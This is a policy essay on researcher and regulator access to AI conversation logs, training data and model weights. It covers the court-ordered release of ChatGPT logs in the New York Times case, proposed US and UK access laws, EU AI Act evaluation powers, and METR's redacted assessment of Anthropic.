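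WildChat also identifies users only by scrambled internet addresses. These can change, and families often share one, so researchers cannot reliably follow one person. LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of similar size, covers 25 models but contains less information about its users, according to *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026). The original WildChat conversations involve models far behind those of 2026, though the team has since released a larger version.

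### The New York Times case against OpenAI

News organisations have obtained far more ChatGPT conversations than any outside researcher has, because a court ordered OpenAI to hand them over. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and want to know how often ChatGPT reproduces their articles.

In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, even if a user had asked for deletion or privacy laws might require it (*In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig.*; Wang, 2025). The duty to keep new conversations ended for most users that September. Until then, users could not rely on deletion, one of the few ways they had to protect themselves.

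The publishers first proposed a sample of 1.4 billion conversations, later asked the court for 120 million, and eventually accepted 20 million. OpenAI then began removing identifying details from the sample. It wanted to search the sample and produce only the conversations related to the publishers' articles. The publishers wanted all 20 million, and in November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to provide them.

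OpenAI (2025) objected that disclosing 20 million conversations would expose millions of people who had nothing to do with the case. The publishers estimated that between 0.001 and 0.006 per cent of the conversations, or 200 to 1,200, were relevant. OpenAI added that removing names would not fully protect the other users. In 2006 AOL released the searches of 650,000 users without their names, and two New York Times reporters identified one woman from her searches.

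OpenAI argued that the intrusion on privacy was out of proportion to the needs of the case. It did not cite any privacy statute that prohibited the handover. Its objection was stronger than Facebook's objection to the NYU extension, because the logs contained strangers' private conversations and OpenAI had proposed a narrower alternative.

Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026, finding that Wang's rulings were "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", as quoted in ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. OpenAI had relied on a case in which an appeals court overturned an order to disclose thousands of wiretapped conversations. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), Stein replied that the people in that case had been recorded secretly and perhaps illegally, while ChatGPT's users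 had given OpenAI their text voluntarily. He also thought that conversations containing none of the publishers' articles could be relevant, because they might help OpenAI argue fair use.

The argument about voluntary use is not very convincing, because someone who tells a chatbot about an illness has not agreed to show the conversation to a newspaper's lawyers. The argument about relevance is better, since nobody can tell how often ChatGPT copies articles without counting the conversations in which it doesn't. But the total number of those conversations might have been enough. The users' main protections were the removal of identifying details and a protective order restricting access to the logs.

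In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The publishers also complained that OpenAI had made billions of redactions that hid the names of news outlets and reporters, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Faces Sanctions Fight Over ChatGPT Logs*. If they are right, redactions meant to protect users removed the details the publishers most needed to search for.

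In July the publishers asked the court to penalise OpenAI, alleging that it had deleted logs and concealed for two years that it had tools to search them (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). The publishers based their allegations partly on an OpenAI employee's testimony, according to *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026). OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false" (World IP Review, *NYT accuses OpenAI of lying and destroying evidence*). If the allegations are true, OpenAI could have offered its narrower alternative much earlier.

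The court does not appear to have decided on penalties by December 2026. In early November, the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on whether the case could be decided without a trial, as Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

### Which method suits which question?

Each method answers some privacy objections and leaves others open:

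| Method | Who can read the conversations | Objection it answers | Objection that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company reports, or a tool the company runs for researchers | No outsider | Strangers would read private text | Users did not agree to the study |
| Donation to a research team | The team, or only its software | Users did not agree | Other people in the conversations did not agree |
| Public collections | Anyone | Users did not agree | Nobody can recall the copies if someone is identified |
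| Court order | The parties' lawyers and experts | The text would circulate freely, with names | Users had no choice, and most of the text is irrelevant |

To study dependence on chatbots, researchers need the same person's conversations over several months. Anthropic drew a separate random sample for each study, and says it would have to revisit its privacy analysis before supporting research that follows people over time. Researchers can use donated conversations for this, but only from volunteers. Once ChatGPT comes under Article 40(4) of the DSA, a vetted researcher could ask OpenAI for linked conversations from a random sample of users. Such a dataset would be extremely sensitive, because a year of someone's questions can identify them even if no single question does.

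Donated conversations are a poor source for studying misuse, because few people will hand over evidence that they tried to commit fraud. Anthropic's tool can find misuse among ordinary users, but researchers studying why safeguards fail cannot see the clusters that the company withheld. The court-ordered logs may contain evidence of both misuse and safeguard failures, but the publishers obtained them to prove copyright infringement, and researchers cannot use them to study anything else.

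A specialist usually has to read the whole exchange to assess bad advice. A doctor cannot tell from a cluster called "medication questions" whether Claude missed a dangerous interaction between two drugs. She could find out from donated or public conversations, but she would not know whether the patient took the drugs. To learn that, researchers have to ask the patient, as they asked participants in the eight-person browser study.

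## Proposals to extend researcher access to frontier model audits

Anthropic chose the three groups that studied Claude's conversations, and it may never repeat the exercise. A law could give researchers access without an invitation. The United States and the United Kingdom have taken steps towards such a law for social networks. Governments are also working out how to examine frontier models, but mostly through officials or approved contractors.

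### The US bill on platform data

The main American proposal is the U.S. Congress' *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act* (2025). Senators Christopher Coons, a Democrat, and Bill Cassidy, a Republican, introduced it on 1 December 2025. The National Science Foundation, a federal agency that funds research, would approve researchers and projects in consultation with the FTC. Approved researchers could then get privacy-protected access to large platforms' data, according to PolicySoup's *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act*. The act would apply to platforms with at least 50 million unique US users in most months.

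The bill would also protect researchers and journalists who gather public information themselves. According to PolicyRisk, platforms could not sue those who used methods that the bill allows, worked in the public interest, kept to their stated purpose and took reasonable steps to protect privacy. The protection would not cover some sensitive material, including biometric and genetic data, obscene images, and intimate images that the researcher knows to be non-consensual. Nadine Farid Johnson of the Knight First Amendment Institute welcomed the bill in a statement released by Senator Coons's office (2026), saying that people who study platforms work "under the threat of serious legal liability".

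Such a law would probably have defeated X's claim that CCDH broke its terms by collecting public tweets, but not the claims about the borrowed Brandwatch login. It would have helped the NYU team less, because Facebook closed their accounts and never sued them.

A version of the bill from the 2021–22 Congress would also have protected platforms from lawsuits brought merely because they released data to approved researchers, provided they had followed the privacy and security rules, according to a summary from Senator Coons's office. This would have given platforms much less reason to turn researchers away.

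The current bill is still with the Senate's commerce committee. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, so its sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce it.

### The British power and the Taskforce's report

So far, section 125 of the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 only gives ministers the power to make regulations requiring online services to give researchers information for studies of online safety.

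Smart Data Research UK, a publicly funded programme, set up the Social Platforms Data Access Taskforce to examine how such access could work. The Taskforce consulted researchers, regulators and civil society groups for a year and published its final report on 9 September 2026. *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data* (Gardener, 2026) summarises the three routes the Taskforce recommended.

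The Taskforce wants regulators to issue clearer guidance soon on scraping for research in the public interest, and its lead author suggests that a statutory safe harbour could follow (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). The Taskforce would also standardise data donation. Volunteers might eventually be able to share data continuously instead of downloading an archive once.

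The most ambitious option is an independent intermediary with a basis in law. It would accredit researchers, manage the data and arrange secure access to information that researchers cannot get through scraping or data donation. Boutopoulou proposes building it in stages because its governance, funding and technical design are still undecided. The government does not have to follow the report's advice.

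### What would carry over to a frontier model

Both proposals suit services that have many users and show much of their content in public, but a frontier model may have neither feature. A company can use its most capable model internally for months before selling access to it, and a threshold of 50 million users would exclude that model. The British power covers services under the Online Safety Act, which Parliament wrote mainly for social networks and search engines. A chatbot that never searches the web might therefore fall outside that power, as it might fall outside the DSA.

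The privacy conditions in the American bill would transfer more easily to model audits, since a researcher who prompts a chatbot can also keep to a stated purpose and protect any personal data in the answers. But the bill's exclusions would cause trouble, because an auditor who tests whether an image generator will undress a photograph of a real person may produce the kind of image that the bill leaves unprotected.

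The British idea of an intermediary could work well for conversation logs. An independent body could choose the researchers and run their queries, which would reduce their dependence on the company. It would be less useful for other material, because users' privacy is only one of the obstacles:

| What an auditor may need | What stands in the way | What might provide access |
|---|---|---|
| Model behaviour, meaning replies to test prompts | Terms of service and account suspensions | Voluntary safe harbours, or a law like the American bill that covers chatbots |
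| Conversation logs | Users' privacy and the GDPR | Data donation, or Article 40(4) of the DSA for ChatGPT |
| Training data | Copyright, trade secrets and the privacy of people in the data | No right for researchers; the GDPR's research exemption helps only those who already have the data |
| Model weights | Security, trade secrets and sometimes the GDPR | Models that anyone can download, or the European Commission's powers for its own experts |
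| Internal records of use and incidents | Trade secrets and security | Article 40(4) for some records about ChatGPT, government evaluation, or an invitation from the company |

The AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training content, but they do not have to show anyone the content itself.

### When a model contains personal data

The Irish data protection authority asked the EDPB whether a model's weights can be personal data. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the Board replied that regulators must decide case by case. Training can leave personal data "absorbed" in a model's parameters, even though the model contains no file or row about anyone. A developer might still argue that the weights cannot be personal data because they are numbers.

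The Board treats a model trained on personal data as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract the data directly from the model or obtain them through prompts, whether on purpose or by accident. Regulators should consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, taking account of cost, time and available technology. Some models can never be anonymous, such as one fine-tuned on recordings of a person's voice to imitate it.

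The answer can also depend on who has access. The Board says regulators may expect different levels of testing for a model the public can use and one only employees can reach. It also says some protections affect only the model's answers. For example, a filter may stop a chatbot from giving out a phone number, but someone who has the weights may still get the number by running the model without the filter.

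An auditor with the weights might recover personal data that an ordinary user could not. If so, the developer would be disclosing personal data by sharing the weights, and both the developer and an independent auditor would need a legal basis. The European Data Protection Board also expects an organisation that deploys another company's model to check whether the developer used personal data unlawfully to build it. A regulator could apply the same reasoning to auditors, which would be a problem if the audit was meant to find out whether the training was lawful.

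None of this prohibits a developer from giving auditors the weights. Both could rely on legitimate interests as their legal basis, and the auditor could run tests on the developer's computers without taking a copy of the weights. The Board lists restricted access and legal safeguards among the factors that affect whether anyone can identify people from a model. A developer that tells regulators its model is anonymous cannot consistently tell an auditor that data protection law prevents it from sharing the weights.

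The Opinion gives developers a reason to invite outside tests. Under the Opinion, regulators assessing a claim that a model is anonymous should consider how thoroughly the model has been tested against known attacks, and by whom. It cites 2023 work by Nasr, Carlini and others, who got ChatGPT to repeat training data. The Board expects more such research to help regulators judge the risks, but researchers who attempt it may lose their accounts.

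Access to training data raises a harder question under the GDPR. The EDPB cites a Court of Justice ruling that, unless an exception applies, the ban on processing special category data covers an entire dataset if it contains even one sensitive item that could not be separated from the rest when the data was collected. Text scraped from the web will almost always contain something about a person's health or politics, so an auditor who wanted a copy would probably need a national research law or another exception.

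### Who can examine models under EU law

The European Commission has the strongest existing power to evaluate AI models. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models under Article 92 of the AI Act, either to check compliance when a developer's documents are not enough or to investigate systemic risks. It can demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and fine a developer that refuses.

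Under this power, the Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation, but researchers cannot apply for access to study their own questions. They can send findings to the Act's scientific panel, whose members can alert the Commission to a risk, which could prompt an evaluation, but researchers have no right to make the panel act.

Developers can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to help show that they comply with the AI Act. In the chapter on safety and security, they promise to give an adequate number of independent external evaluators free access to their most capable released models, and not to take "legal or technical retaliation" against these evaluators for testing a model or publishing findings. This should rule out account suspensions as well as lawsuits, so the code comes closer than HackerOne's statement to what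 Longpre and colleagues proposed.

The protection applies only if evaluators do not deliberately disrupt the service, endanger public safety or use their findings to threaten anyone. They must also follow the developer's disclosure procedure, which normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days.

The code's privacy condition is fairly practical. Evaluators must not intentionally access or use confidential user data in violation of EU law. If they come across such data, they must collect only what is necessary, avoid spreading it and delete it as soon as the law allows. Unlike the safe harbour proposed in 2024, the code does not require them to stop testing when this happens, so a careful study of memorisation has a better chance of qualifying.

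But developers choose the evaluators, although they must publish their selection criteria. The promise concerns systemic risks such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model, so someone studying bias in hiring may not qualify. A developer does not have to provide access if its model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the code's process. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign in 2025.

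### The American bills and the White House accord

Members of Congress had put forward three substantial proposals for regulating frontier AI by early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

The FRONTIER Act began in July as a bipartisan bill that would have required independent audits and incident reports and set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan's revised version leaves stronger state laws in place and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is stricter because a developer would need approval before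 releasing an advanced model. Both bills leave the testing to independent verification organisations.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would instead place government evaluators inside AI companies. The evaluators would test models before companies used them internally and before release. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to take effect.

Hashim and colleagues do not mention a right for academics or reporters to test models under any of the three proposals. A verification organisation may well be independent of the developer, but a researcher with her own question would have to persuade the organisation to investigate. Like the platform bill, FRONTIER and MONITOR will lapse in January unless Congress passes them.

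The White House has moved faster by relying on voluntary commitments. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The deadline is part of a "nonbinding accord", according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

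These auditors may see much more than an outsider could, but they would be contractors chosen by the companies they examine. The first DSA audits, such as Meta's, showed how lenient auditors can be when the company pays them.

### What Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment

Some evaluators already have deep access by invitation. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, while keeping the right to require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

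METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Its staff spent eleven weeks at the company, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic models for the work.

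METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was quite uncertain and would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators wrote that they could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Readers therefore cannot check most of the reasoning. The evaluators' agreement let them disclose the redactions and say whether their findings depended on the missing material. Anthropic told them the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

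Anthropic withheld the evidence to protect its knowledge of how to build AI, not users' privacy, so an exemption from data protection law would not have made the company publish it.

METR also reviewed a private version of Anthropic's August risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Readers with only the public version had much less evidence for judging this disagreement.

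A British House of Commons committee then asked Anthropic for the full assessment. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December because the missing information was highly commercially sensitive. White conceded that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*).

Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, answered the same day in a letter with the same title (Byrne, 2026). He accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material, but argued that Anthropic could still show it to the committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December. His argument was a good one, because a parliamentary committee does not develop AI models and could help Anthropic's rivals only by leaking the report.

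The case does not show that privacy is unimportant in other audits. METR was studying the pace of research, which hardly involves users' data. If it had been studying how Claude responds to people with depression, users' privacy would have been a serious reason to withhold evidence. But many of the questions governments worry about most, such as whether a model could help someone build a weapon, are more like METR's.

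Only a few organisations get this kind of access. METR has worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which have given it access to their models and free use of them. It also provides technical assistance to the European AI Office. Regulators may therefore rely on experts who need the companies' goodwill for much of their other work.

### Should researchers have a legal right of access?

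A statutory right would let someone other than the company decide what must stay secret. METR could tell readers about the redactions only because Anthropic had agreed to let it do so. A company with worse results could refuse such a visit or choose a less demanding evaluator. EU law already has better ways to handle secrets, since Article 40(4) of the DSA and the ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* both leave disputes over them to a regulator or court.

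Unlike a developer's promise, a law could also protect researchers from third parties' copyright claims, and it could shield a cooperative developer from lawsuits over the data it released, as the earlier version of the American platform bill would have done.

Security is the most serious objection to sharing model weights. A thief who copies them can remove the model's safeguards, and the developer can never get the copy back. If 20 universities each held the weights, the thief would need to break into only the least secure one. The objection is much weaker if researchers work on the developer's premises or through an API with extra functions, both of which the EU's code allows for.

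Trade secret claims are harder to assess because a company can have both commercial and safety reasons for secrecy. If the evidence that Anthropic redacted would help other developers move faster, publishing it could add to the risk METR was measuring. Anthropic could also lose its lead, and an outsider cannot tell which concern mattered more. Confidential access avoids publication, but researchers who have seen how one company trains its models may later work for another. A law could make them wait before taking such a job, but this would deter some good candidates, since AI companies employ many of the people with the right skills.

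Giving researchers a right to conversation logs could harm the users audits are meant to protect. A company can supply a year of someone's linked conversations only if it has kept them, and a broad access law might require it to keep text that users wanted to delete. The court order in the New York Times case had that effect for several months. Government access adds another danger, because an official who reads logs to study a chatbot's behaviour will also learn what people told it about their health, immigration status or a crime.

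The law could bar government evaluators from seeing deleted conversations and from passing anything about users to the police or other agencies. It could also require them to show why they need real conversations instead of test prompts or aggregate data. They would rarely need real conversations to test whether a model can write malware or help with a weapon.

Even a well-drafted right of access would not guarantee good audits. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. METR needed eleven weeks at a single company, so a regulator would have to limit how many teams could visit. The regulator would also have to decide on applications faster than the Irish regulator does under the DSA, or the company might replace the model before the audit began.

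These objections are weak against the simplest kind of access, prompting a released chatbot, because the researcher sees neither the weights nor anyone else's logs. Congress could extend the platform bill's safe harbour to researchers who do this, with an exception for the most dangerous subjects, before deciding who gets other kinds of access.
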